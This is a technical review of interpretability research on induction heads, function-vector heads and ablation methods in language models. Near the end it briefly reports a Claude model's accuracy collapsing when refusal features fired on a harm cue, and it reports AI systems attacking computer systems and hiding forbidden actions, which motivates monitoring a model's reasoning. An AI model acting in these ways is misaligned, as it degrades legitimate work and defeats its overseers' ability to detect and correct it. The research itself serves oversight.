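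To test the connection more directly, they used their modified architecture, in which each key can mix in the previous token's key:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}.$$

The model learns $\alpha$ separately for each head, and $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models went through the phase change and two-layer models went through it earlier. This result is better evidence than the timing, but it comes only from very small models. The change also gives every head information about the previous token, which could help with tasks other than induction.

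The best evidence comes from ablation. In small attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference seemed to come from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their full-scale models. Larger models have more heads to test and each test takes more compute, so they estimated that testing a model ten times larger would take about 21 times as much compute.

They graded their own evidence as follows:

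| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

For large models, the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning had no causal support. Olsson and colleagues also point out that large models have room for kinds of composition that small ones don't, and that these might form during the same phase change as induction heads.

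The hypothesis in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also covers heads that match more loosely, such as the translation head. Most later studies chose heads by exact matching, so they do not fully test that hypothesis.

### Removing induction heads from larger models

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova ran the missing ablations on two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They measured few-shot accuracy instead of the token-loss difference. They mean-ablated the top 1% or 3% of heads by prefix-matching score. As matched controls, they ablated random heads from the same layers. The top 1% is only about ten of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads.

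In some prompts, the model had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they alternated, like "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. In others, it had to label pairs of words by their categories, such as a fruit followed by an animal, using four meaningless labels. The table shows accuracy with 10 examples for the letters and 20 for the word pairs. Guessing would give 50% and 25%, respectively.

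| Intervention | Llama, letters | Llama, word pairs | InternLM, letters | InternLM, word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 78.3% | 88.1% | 77.3% |
| Remove top 1% | 59.7% | 55.2% | 73.4% | 67.9% |
| Block induction pattern in top 1% | 65.3% | 59.8% | 72.1% | 65.4% |
| Remove random 1% | 85.9% | 76.5% | 86.9% | 76.8% |
| Remove top 3% | 51.5% | 40.8% | 72.5% | 41.3% |
| Block induction pattern in top 3% | 58.7% | 45.2% | 61.2% | 37.4% |
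| Remove random 3% | 79.7% | 71.4% | 84.1% | 73.1% |

Removing about ten heads cost Llama-3-8B 31.6 percentage points on the letter task, while removing random heads cost 5.4.

The results on standard language tasks were similar but less uniform. Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over a prompt with none. On a task about whether sentences are subjective, removing Llama-3-8B's top 1% of heads eliminated 63.8% of this improvement, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On a sentiment task it eliminated 113%, so the model did worse with the examples than without them. On hate-speech detection, however, removing the top heads had no more effect than removing random ones.

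Crosbie and Shutova blocked the induction pattern by stopping tokens from attending to whatever had followed earlier tokens of the same kind. In Llama-3-8B, this hurt performance nearly as much as removing the heads, and in InternLM2-20B it usually hurt more. A blocked head still attends to other tokens, so it may write misleading information, which could explain why blocking was sometimes worse than removal.

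They conclude that the heads depend on the induction pattern. But the block also stops the final colon from attending to any of the labels that followed earlier colons. That would disable any head that reads the examples' labels, whether it copies them or uses them to work out the task.

### Function-vector heads

A function vector is a model's summary of a task, computed from examples. To extract one, researchers average the outputs of certain heads over many prompts that demonstrate the same task. Adding this average to the residual stream can make the model perform the task without any examples. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests this in Gemma-2-2B on patterns in which the first item returns after the second (ABA). Adding the function vector raised accuracy without examples from 1% to 86%. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy was 0.5%.

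The heads that supply this information are function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with induction heads in 12 models, including all four sizes of GPT-2. To score a head, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced the head's output with $\bar a$, its average output on correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ increased:

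$$S_{\text{FV}} = p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ a := \bar a) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt}).$$

In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score had no overlap with the top 2% by induction score. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. The two scores were still related. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly high by function-vector score.

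Removing the top induction heads could therefore remove some function-vector heads too. To separate their effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, then ablated function-vector heads while sparing the top 2% of induction heads. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced few-shot accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced it little more than removing random heads did. In models with more than 345 million parameters, however, removing induction heads damaged the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew.

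In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, including GPT-2 small, neither kind of head affected the token-loss difference significantly more than random heads did. This contrasts with Olsson and colleagues' results in small attention-only models. Redundancy or the MLPs might explain the difference, but the result gives little support to the idea that L5H5 and similar heads produce most of GPT-2 small's in-context learning.

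In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found the same split in three newer models of about 3 billion parameters. They also measured the damage at each position in a 4,096-token context. The damage from removing function-vector heads mostly leveled off after the early tokens, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. A measure that subtracts late loss from early loss will therefore reflect the removal of induction heads more than the removal of function-vector heads.

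One of the three models was a standard transformer. Kapl and colleagues had built the second by duplicating layers during training, and the third ran some of its layers twice. Few-shot accuracy depended more on induction heads in the second and third models than in the standard one, so Yin and Steinhardt's result may not apply equally to every architecture.

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) found two groups of function-vector heads in three Pythia models, with one group working against the other. Removing both groups together therefore shows only their net effect.

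The function-vector score can also miss heads that a model needs for a task. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model learned from 16 examples to add one to every sum, so that 2 + 2 made 5. It applied this rule correctly to 86% of new problems. Removing six heads reduced that accuracy to zero, and the model did ordinary addition perfectly instead. None of the six are function-vector heads. They seem to work like induction heads that pass on a function instead of a token.

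### From induction heads to function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. At about 2 million tokens per step, the induction heads appeared after roughly 2 billion tokens, close to the phase change that Olsson and colleagues found. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the same time and continued to rise gradually.

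Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, and those scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism.

Another possibility is that these heads still perform induction but also have other functions, so their attention is more divided. Yin and Steinhardt think this is less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still greatly reduced few-shot accuracy. Neither explanation accounts for the function-vector heads that had low induction scores throughout training.

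### How far the two results conflict

Crosbie and Shutova found that removing induction heads severely damages few-shot learning, while Yin and Steinhardt found that it hardly matters in larger models. Much of the disagreement comes from their methods. Crosbie and Shutova removed induction heads without excluding those that were also function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt did the same, they also found that removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads.

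The two papers also used different tasks, so both papers' conclusions could be right for their own tasks. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the right label was normally somewhere in the prompt, so a head could find a similar example and copy its label. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks required a word that was not in the prompt.

For heads that have both high induction scores and high function-vector scores, Crosbie and Shutova's analysis attributes the damage from removing them to induction, while Yin and Steinhardt attribute it to function vectors. Sparing the top 2% doesn't fully separate the two, because the remaining function-vector heads may still have fairly high induction scores.

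A function-vector head might find relevant examples through a loose form of induction that tests on random tokens don't detect. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* cites an earlier finding that function-vector heads largely overlap with symbolic induction heads, which continue abstract patterns such as ABA regardless of the items in them. If this holds more widely, Olsson and colleagues may have been partly right about loose induction, even though the standard score is a poor way to find the heads responsible. Repeating Crosbie and Shutova's experiments while leaving function-vector heads intact would help settle the question.

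### Heads that copy whole words

Changing the score is another way to look for looser copying. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues looked for heads that copy a whole word even when the model splits it into several tokens, as "waxwing" might be split into "w", "ax" and "wing".

Their prompts contain random tokens followed by such a word, then the same random tokens again. Just before the word is due to repeat, an ordinary induction head should promote only "w". A head that also promotes "ax", the token after next, may be carrying the whole word. To test a head, Feucht and colleagues took its output at this position and inserted it into a prompt whose first half had different tokens. If $c_2$ is the word's second token, the head's score is

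$$\text{concept copying} = p(c_2 \mid \text{altered prompt, head's output restored}) - p(c_2 \mid \text{altered prompt}),$$

averaged over 1,024 names and phrases. For comparison, they scored token copying by using random tokens and measuring the probability of the very next one.

In four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, the heads with the highest concept-copying scores overlapped little with the top token-copying heads, and the two scores were uncorrelated. The concept heads usually attended to the end of the word, while the token heads attended to the next token, so the standard induction score tends to miss concept heads. The induction score is only a rough guide even to token copying, since its correlation with the token-copying score in Llama-2-7B was 0.63.

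Removing the concept heads from Llama-2-7B made it worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but did not impair exact copying. Removing the token heads destroyed its ability to copy nonsense but left translation intact. The model could still copy English words after losing either group. With 32 token heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy. Llama-3-8B, after the same removal, rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

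The separation was weaker for one-token words, and removing token heads from Pythia-6.9B gave less clear results. Still, Feucht and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that in-context learning can involve a kind of copying that the standard score does not measure.

### Recalling a list in order

Induction heads should matter most when a task requires exact copying in order. Bajaj and colleagues tested this in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using a method from research on human memory. They gave each model 500 common words in random order, then repeated one from the middle of the list. They averaged the model's predictions for the next word over 5,000 shuffles.

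When a word repeated, several models favored the word that had followed it the first time. The preference was strongest in the base version of Gemma-2-9B, which gave that word a probability of 7.1%, compared with 0.2% for an even guess among the 500 words. One repeated word is little reason to expect the rest of the list to repeat, so a low probability is reasonable. Llama-3.1-8B showed almost no preference.

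Removing the top 30 induction heads reduced Gemma's probability from 7.1% to 0.2%. Removing 30 random heads reduced it to 2.2%, so only part of the effect was specific to induction heads. The contrast was clearer in the instruction-tuned Mistral model, where the probability was 4.3% with one induction head removed and 1.4% with 100 removed, but 6.9% with 100 random heads removed.

A second experiment tested recall more directly. Each prompt showed lists of 14 letters, with an exact copy after every list, and the model had to copy the last one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the correct next letter 98% of the time, though it had shown little preference for the next word in the first experiment. Its accuracy fell to 28% without the top 50 induction heads and to 90% without 50 random heads.

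With 100 heads removed, the comparison was much less useful. Llama's figure was 12% without the induction heads and 21% without the random heads, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did worse without the random heads than without the induction heads. Bajaj and colleagues also didn't match the random heads to the induction heads by layer. Their smaller ablations support a role for induction heads in ordered copying, but ordered copying is already close to the behavior the induction score measures.

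### Training with copying suppressed

Ablation shows what a finished model depends on, but not whether it needed induction heads to learn other abilities. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, studied this by training two models with a billion parameters each. For one of them, they ignored the loss on every token that completed a pair already present in the text. The token at position $j$ did not count if, for some earlier position $i$,

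$$(x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j).$$

The model could still read these tokens, but it was never rewarded for predicting them. They made up 31.7% of the training text.

The model trained without copying was 66% less accurate than the ordinary one at repeating random tokens. It also did worse on 17 of the 19 tasks where the answer was in the prompt and the difference was statistically significant. Results were mixed on tasks that normally required a new answer, where 13 of the 21 significant differences were in its favor.

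| Task | Ordinary training | Copying suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Present to past tense | 54.6% | 78.8% |
| Singular to plural | 62.0% | 77.1% |
| Sentiment | 64.1% | 15.8% |
| Topic of a news story | 34.5% | 7.4% |
| Person to instrument | 23.7% | 1.4% |

The last three tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples. Şahin and colleagues repeated the tests using only examples whose answers differed from the right one, and the model trained without copying did better in 20 of 21 significant comparisons. However, this change favors a model that avoids repetition, because every answer in the prompt is now wrong.

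The training also taught the model to avoid repetition. Suppose "New York" has appeared and the text reaches "New" again. The loss excludes the next word if it is "York" but includes any other word, so the model learns from the cases where copying would be wrong. As training continued, the model became worse at repeating natural text, and its token-loss difference became negative.

Şahin and colleagues then measured the token-loss difference using only tokens that copying could not predict. On this measure, the model trained without copying did slightly better than the ordinary one, and it improved gradually. This suggests that the abrupt phase change mostly reflects the ability to copy.

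The model with suppressed copying still had heads with high induction scores. Its top ten heads averaged 0.40, compared with 0.61 in the ordinary model, and one scored nearly 1. But six of the ten made the correct repeated token less likely. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn many few-shot tasks with little reward for copying, but not that it can learn them without attending to earlier matches.

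Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added repeated blocks of random tokens to the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters, keeping compute the same. This made induction heads more active but did not consistently improve few-shot performance. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on tasks like those used to find function vectors. Removing its top induction heads also reduced few-shot performance by a larger proportion than it did in the models trained on extra repetition, where induction was spread more redundantly across heads.

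## Repeating the analysis in larger models

One run of a model gives the induction scores of all its heads, so scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama-3-8B is only slightly harder than scoring the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The later steps are harder to repeat. The compute needed to ablate every head grows quickly with model size, and the heads that matter for a task in one model may hardly matter in another. Most newer models also differ from GPT-2 in ways that affect how induction can work.

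### The cost of removing every head

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 head ablations, all on their smaller models. Their estimate that a model ten times larger takes about 21 times as much compute to test means that, for a model with $N$ parameters,

$$\text{cost} \propto N^{1.33}.$$

The compute for one run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, $N$. Larger models also have more heads to test, so the total compute is estimated to grow as $N^{1.33}$. By this estimate, testing a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 4,600 times as much compute as testing GPT-2 small.

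The number of heads does not follow size very closely, though, so it is better to count them. The last column of the table multiplies each model's size by its number of heads, both relative to GPT-2 small.

| Model | Parameters | Heads | Cost from the formula | Cost from counting heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 144 | 1 | 1 |
| Pythia 1B | 1 billion | 128 | 16 | 7 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 billion | 256 | 16 | 14 |
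| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 1,024 | 255 | 459 |

These figures are for removing heads one at a time. Because heads can be redundant, a researcher may also want to test pairs. Llama-3-8B has 523,776 pairs, compared with 10,296 in GPT-2 small.

Attribution patching avoids most of the cost by estimating every ablation from one gradient calculation. If $a$ is a head's output, $a'$ is its replacement and $m$ is the measure of behaviour, then

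$$\Delta m \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

A forward run gives $a$ for every head, and a backward pass gives every gradient. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward runs, so the whole calculation takes about as much as three. For Llama-3-8B, 1,024 separate ablations would take roughly 340 times as much compute.

Attribution patching assumes that the measure changes linearly with the head's output. In the earlier example, two heads each add 4 to the logit difference between " Jordan" and " Brown". Attribution patching correctly estimates that removing one of them lowers the logit difference by 4. But it estimates that the log-probability of " Jordan" falls by 0.0013 nats, when the true figure is 0.018, because the model already gives " Jordan" a probability close to 1 and the gradient there is near zero. The method also misses backup heads that write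 nothing until another head is removed. It is therefore best for shortlisting heads to ablate properly.

### A ratio in place of a score

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, published in May 2026, Yongzhong Xu looked for induction heads in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The main test used 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each sequence contained a random pair A B surrounded by filler and ended with a second A, so an induction head should attend from the last position to B.

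Xu scored each head by its selectivity, which compares its attention to B with its attention to a typical other position:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to B}}{\text{average attention to another position}}.$$

The paper formally defines selectivity as a ratio whose denominator is the attention each position would get if attention were spread evenly. That ratio could not exceed 255 on these sequences, but the paper reports selectivities as high as about 100 million for previous-token heads, so Xu must have divided by measured attention instead.

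Xu counted a head as part of the induction circuit if its selectivity was at least 50. If a head gives B a share $a$ of its attention and spreads the rest evenly over the other 255 positions, it reaches the threshold when

$$\frac{a}{(1-a)/255} = 50,$$

which means $a \approx 0.16$. A head that gave B 0.935 of its attention, which is GPT-2 small's top induction score in Saldaña Ulloa's tests, would have a selectivity of about 3,700. The threshold is therefore fairly lenient. Xu chose it because removing every head above it in Pythia 410M brought accuracy on the test down to zero, then used it for the other models.

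### Heads that attend to the first token

Many heads in these models give most of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call this an attention sink. Xu classifies 20% of the heads in a 124-million-parameter model as first-token heads, compared with 54% in Pythia 1B and 78% in OLMo 1B.

A first-token head may still do induction, since induction heads can attend to the first token when they have nothing to match. Labelling each head by its strongest attention pattern can therefore miss induction. Head L11H14 in Pythia 410M has a selectivity of 287 for the first token and 124 for induction, and removing it alone halved the model's accuracy on the induction test.

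Xu's method first ranks heads by how varied their output is. If $p_i$ is the share of a head's output that lies along direction $i$ across the test sequences, its participation ratio is

$$\text{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

The ratio is 1 for a head that always writes in the same direction and 20 for a head that writes equally in 20 directions. Xu adds up this ratio over training to find heads that respond to the content of the text.

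The ranking is a poor guide to induction in models with many attention sinks, because first-token heads and general-purpose heads from the first two layers take many of the top places. In Pythia 410M, removing the six highest-ranked heads lowered accuracy only from 3.7% to 2.1%. Xu then ignored the ranking and checked all 384 heads for induction. Eleven passed the threshold, and removing them lowered accuracy to zero. Only three of the eleven were among the top 30 in the ranking.

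Xu also reports that about 17–19% of heads have an identifiable specialized function in three models with 124 to 410 million parameters. However, Xu tried to classify only the top 30 of 144 heads in two of the models and the top 80 of 384 in the third, which is 21% in each case. Most of those heads fitted some category, so the result was almost bound to be a little under 21%. A second method, based on a noise threshold, gave about 18% for two Pythia models but between 5% and 27% for the models with a billion active parameters.

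### Small circuits and a test near zero

Xu concludes that a circuit of only three to six heads is necessary for induction in every model, although Pythia 410M needed eleven. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 2,000 for the three largest models. OLMoE is a relative of OLMo 1B that has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token.

| Model | Induction heads | Intact model | Without the induction heads | Without random heads from the same layers |
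|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 of 128 | 81 | 5 | 88 |
| OLMo 1B | 3 of 256 | 20 | 1 | 44 |
| OLMoE | 4 of 256 | 96 | 0 | 26 |

The intact models got only 1–5% of the sequences right. Removing three heads from OLMo 1B reduced its correct answers from 20 to 1, which is poor evidence that those heads carry out its induction. In OLMoE, removing four random heads also eliminated most of the correct answers.

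The low accuracy is probably due more to the test than to the models. A single repeated token among more than 250 others is weak evidence that the next token will repeat too. In another test on Pythia 1B, removing a larger set of random heads raised accuracy from 4% to 36%. Removing heads cannot add the ability to copy, so the intact model must have been capable of much better than 4%. Eight more random draws gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28%, and Xu could not find the cause.

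Repeated blocks would give these models stronger evidence for copying, and measuring log-probability would avoid the floor effect. Blocks would also help find heads like GPT-2 small's L5H1, which mostly depends on two matching tokens in a row, because Xu's sequences normally contain only one.

The results on ordinary text are more encouraging, but few. Xu removed OLMoE's four induction heads and tested the model on web text, at positions where the correct next token had already appeared. Removing these heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers, and reduced the correct token's logit 13.5 times as much. Many of these positions have nothing to do with induction, since a word like "the" has nearly always appeared earlier in the text. Xu says that the results for Pythia 410M are in the same direction but gives no figures, and reports no such test for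 Pythia 1B or OLMo 1B.

### The labels do not carry over

A label such as L5H5 identifies a head only within one trained model, even if another model has the same design. Xu trained a small model six times from different random starting points, teaching it to recall a codeword from earlier in the text. One version relied on four heads in its first layer, and removing them lowered its accuracy from 84% to 15%. In the other five versions, the heads that stood out were all in the last three of the model's eight layers.

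Xu also studied a 124-million-parameter model with the same 12 layers of 12 heads as GPT-2 small, trained on FineWeb, a newer collection of web text. Its induction heads are L7H4, L8H5, L8H6, L8H8 and L8H10. None of these is among the six induction heads that researchers have listed for OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which are in layers 5 to 7. The heads were stable once they had formed, and the same five passed the threshold after further training on a different collection of text.

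### Four tasks in three models

Models might still use the same types of head for the same task, even if the heads are in different places. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested this on Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE with four tasks:

- **Indirect object identification:** choosing the right name, as in the Alice and Bob sentences.
- **Greater-than:** completing "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.
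- **Successor:** continuing a sequence such as days of the week.
- **Variable binding:** reading where two people live, then completing a sentence about one of them.

Xu picked groups of heads by their attention patterns and replaced their outputs with averages. For each task, the table shows the group that mattered most and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when Xu replaced its outputs.

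| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | previous-token, −82 | S-Inhibition, −32 | Name Movers, −18 |
| Greater-than | heads attending to the start year, −69 | heads attending to the start year, −1 | previous-token, −6 |
| Successor | heads chosen for attending to the current token, −38 | heads attending to the current token, −81 | previous-token, −58 |
| Variable binding | mostly induction heads, −16 | previous-token, −32 | previous-token, −38 |

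Xu concludes that no two of the 12 combinations have the same main cause at a similar strength. The bottom row seems to contain an exception, since OLMo 1B and OLMoE both depend mainly on previous-token heads for variable binding and lose about 41% of their original accuracy without them. The −81 for OLMo 1B is also less impressive than it looks, because removing five random heads from the same layer produced an average drop of 57.5 points.

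The results for indirect object identification are still strong evidence that circuits differ between models. All three models give the right name a higher logit than the wrong one almost every time, but each depends most on a different type of head. Pythia 1B loses nearly all its accuracy without its previous-token heads. Removing the same heads has no effect on its accuracy at greater-than, so the loss isn't just general damage. Removing the previous-token heads improves accuracy on indirect object identification by 6 points in OLMo 1B and 26 points in OLMoE.

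Removing the induction heads lowered accuracy by only 1 point in Pythia 1B, 3 in OLMo 1B and 1 in OLMoE, but in GPT-2 small it eliminated more than two-thirds of the circuit's logit difference. The two results are not directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues tested the circuit on its own and measured logit difference, which is more sensitive than accuracy. Xu also chose induction heads by exact matching, which could miss heads like the "fuzzy" L5H8 and L5H9 in GPT-2 small's circuit.

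In another part of the study, however, measuring only accuracy would have missed a large effect. Removing S-Inhibition heads from OLMoE barely changed its accuracy on indirect object identification, but reduced its logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95.

Choosing heads by where they attend can even pick out heads that make the model worse. For variable binding in Pythia 1B, Xu first chose five heads that attend to the right city. Removing all five raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, and removing any one of them also helped. Four of the five were mainly first-token heads. After excluding first-token heads, Xu found a group whose removal lowered accuracy by the 16 points in the table. The same filter failed in OLMo 1B, where some first-token heads were doing the task and the heads left after filtering had almost no effect. Xu therefore recommends removing the chosen heads one at a time as well as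 together.

### A different GPT-2

The same paper reports that "GPT-2 124M" cannot do indirect object identification. The right name was its top prediction on 13% of prompts, and it ranked the right name above the wrong one 57% of the time, little better than chance. GPT-2 small scores 92% and 99.3% on similar prompts.

Xu's model appears not to be OpenAI's GPT-2 small. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* uses the label "GPT-2 124M" for the model trained on FineWeb, and the later paper in the same series does not mention a different model. The failure of Xu's model is therefore no reason to doubt the 26-head circuit.

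### How newer designs change the analysis

Instead of adding position vectors as GPT-2 does, most newer open models, including Pythia, OLMo and Llama, rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The attention score becomes

$$s_{ij} \propto x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} R_{i-j} W_K\, x_j,$$

where the rotation $R_{i-j}$ depends on the distance between the two tokens. These models have a slightly different QK circuit for every distance, so a composition score calculated from a single matrix is incomplete. They also have no position vectors for an earlier head to copy, which rules out pointer arithmetic in the form that Olsson and colleagues described for GPT-2. The induction score itself needs no changes, because it uses only the attention pattern.

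Many newer models also save memory by sharing keys and values between attention heads. In Llama-3-8B, each group of four heads shares one set, so a head in an earlier layer that alters the keys alters them for all four.

DeepSeek's large models go further and compress the keys and values of all the heads in a layer into one short vector. *Through the Bottleneck* examines a 114-million-parameter model with this design. At each position, a matrix reduces the residual stream from 512 numbers to 128, and every head computes its values and most of its keys from the result:

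$$c_j = W_{\text{down}}\, x_j, \qquad k_j = W_K\, c_j, \qquad v_j = W_V\, c_j.$$

A separate 16-number part of the key carries position. In the usual form of induction, the previous-token head's output would have to pass through $c_j$ to affect an induction head's keys. At layer 12, a simple classifier identified the current token 73% of the time from $c_j$ and 97% of the time from the full residual stream, so compression makes some information harder to read.

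The study suggests that the model's five induction heads are all in the same layer because they share one compressed vector. The evidence for this is weak. It comes from one training run, with no otherwise identical model using ordinary attention for comparison. The heads' scores, measured on children's stories, are only 0.19 to 0.25. Induction heads can also cluster without compression, as in Xu's FineWeb model, where four of the five are in layer 8.

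OLMoE instead uses a mixture of experts. Each of its MLPs consists of 64 smaller networks, and the model chooses eight of them for each token. Xu noticed that previous-token heads were the most important group for three of OLMoE's four tasks, and proposed that mixture-of-experts models build many abilities on top of these heads. This proposal is based on a single model, and one of the differences is small. On the greater-than task, removing the previous-token heads lowered performance by 6 points, compared with 5 for the task-specific heads. Xu suggests testing the idea on other mixture-of-experts models, such as Mixtral.

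Ablations are also harder to interpret in a mixture-of-experts model. Removing a head changes the residual stream, which may lead the model to choose different experts for a token, and some of the damage could come from that switch. Holding the choice of experts fixed during the ablation would help separate this effect from the head's other effects, much as a pattern-preserving ablation holds later attention patterns fixed.

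### From heads to features

In 2023, Tom Lieberum and colleagues published an early test of circuit analysis at large scale, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* They studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, gets from the text of the right answer to its letter in multiple-choice questions. The standard tools of measuring direct contributions to the logits, inspecting attention patterns and patching activations still worked, and the team used them to find a fairly small set of heads and MLPs that produce the letter.

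Those heads were harder to explain. Some seemed to track an answer's place in the list, such as second or third. When the researchers replaced the usual A, B, C and D with random letters, this explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did.

Crosbie and Shutova, working on Llama-3-8B, and Luger and colleagues, using HeadVis, have continued to study heads in larger models. But if one head does several jobs, knowing that it matters isn't enough to tell which job the model is using. This is one reason much of the work has moved to the features that sparse autoencoders and similar networks find.

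An attribution graph shows how features affect one another on a single prompt. To make one, researchers replace the model's MLPs with transcoders, which imitate an MLP's output using a small number of active features. They then hold the attention patterns at the values from the original run. Suppose feature $s$ is active with strength $f_s$ at position $j$ and writes in direction $d_s$, and feature $t$ at position $i$ reads from direction $e_t$. Ignoring normalization, the connection between them through one head is

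$$f_s\, A_{ij}\, \big(e_t^{\top} W_{OV}\, d_s\big).$$

Adding up such terms shows how much each earlier feature contributed to each later one, without a separate ablation for every connection.

Fixing $A_{ij}$ simplifies the calculation but leaves out the QK circuit, so the graph shows what information moved through a head but not why the head attended where it did. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image generator, also treats attention as constant and notes that earlier work on language models had the same limitation.

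That omits most of the induction mechanism. In the Michael Jordan example, the graph could show the induction head carrying " Jordan" to the last position, but not why the head attended to that token. A researcher using only the graph would miss L4H11 and L2H2, just as they would with pattern-preserving ablations.

### Adding attention to the graphs

Several groups have tried to fill this gap since 2025. Kamath and colleagues, for example, explained attention scores through pairs of query and key features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) lists related attempts, such as finding which directions in the queries and keys match, and which directions two heads use to communicate.

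In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic used feature pairs to explain a drop in Claude Haiku 3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The model answered all 129 test questions correctly, but when they added a sentence suggesting that the user would use the answer to cause harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing between two options would give. Key features for detecting harm had combined with a query feature for refusal to lower the correct answer's attention score, an effect that a graph with fixed attention patterns would not have explained. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

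Another approach is to train the model so that its attention is easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares ordinary GPT-2 with a model trained to attend to fewer positions. It uses ten attribution graphs, on tasks including indirect object identification and greater-than, to measure how many heads and pairs of positions carried each connection. To account for 90% of a connection, the sparse model needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. In one example, five heads accounted for 80% of the total in the sparse model, versus more than 40 in ordinary GPT-2. This makes the sparse model easier to study, but its circuits may differ from those of the original.

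*Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, November 2026), an informal post, applies the feature approach to all of GPT-2's attention. To replace the QK circuit, nuppal trains two transcoders in every layer, one for queries and one for keys. Each represents a token with about 10 to 20 active features, and the usual formula then gives the attention score from the rebuilt query and key. A single score breaks down into 100 to 400 feature pairs, so the explanation is complete only if most of those pairs contribute very little.

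Reading connections directly from the weights is still difficult, even with features. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes how the weights can strongly connect two features that never interact on real text. A model has more features than dimensions, so their directions overlap, and some of the resulting connections are useless or harmful. Anthropic had already found many connections in Claude Haiku 3.5 between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Composition scores between heads have a similar weakness.

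Some researchers question whether models need to be broken into features. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can understand most individual neurons in modern networks as they are, and that researchers misread early examples of single neurons with unrelated functions. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. The essay is about neurons, so it would not settle whether attention heads are as easy to understand.

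### Less effort on complete explanations

Two of the groups that did much of this research have since changed their priorities. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now tries to solve specific safety problems and measures its progress by experiment. The paper's first author, Neel Nanda, also wrote the TransformerLens notebook.

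Anthropic's interpretability team, which published much of the original work on induction heads, made a similar announcement on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team previously aimed mainly to fully understand how models work by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proven difficult, and the team now favors research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new ways to describe what a model is thinking at different levels of detail.

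Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the model was thinking when this happens. Reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful for this. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

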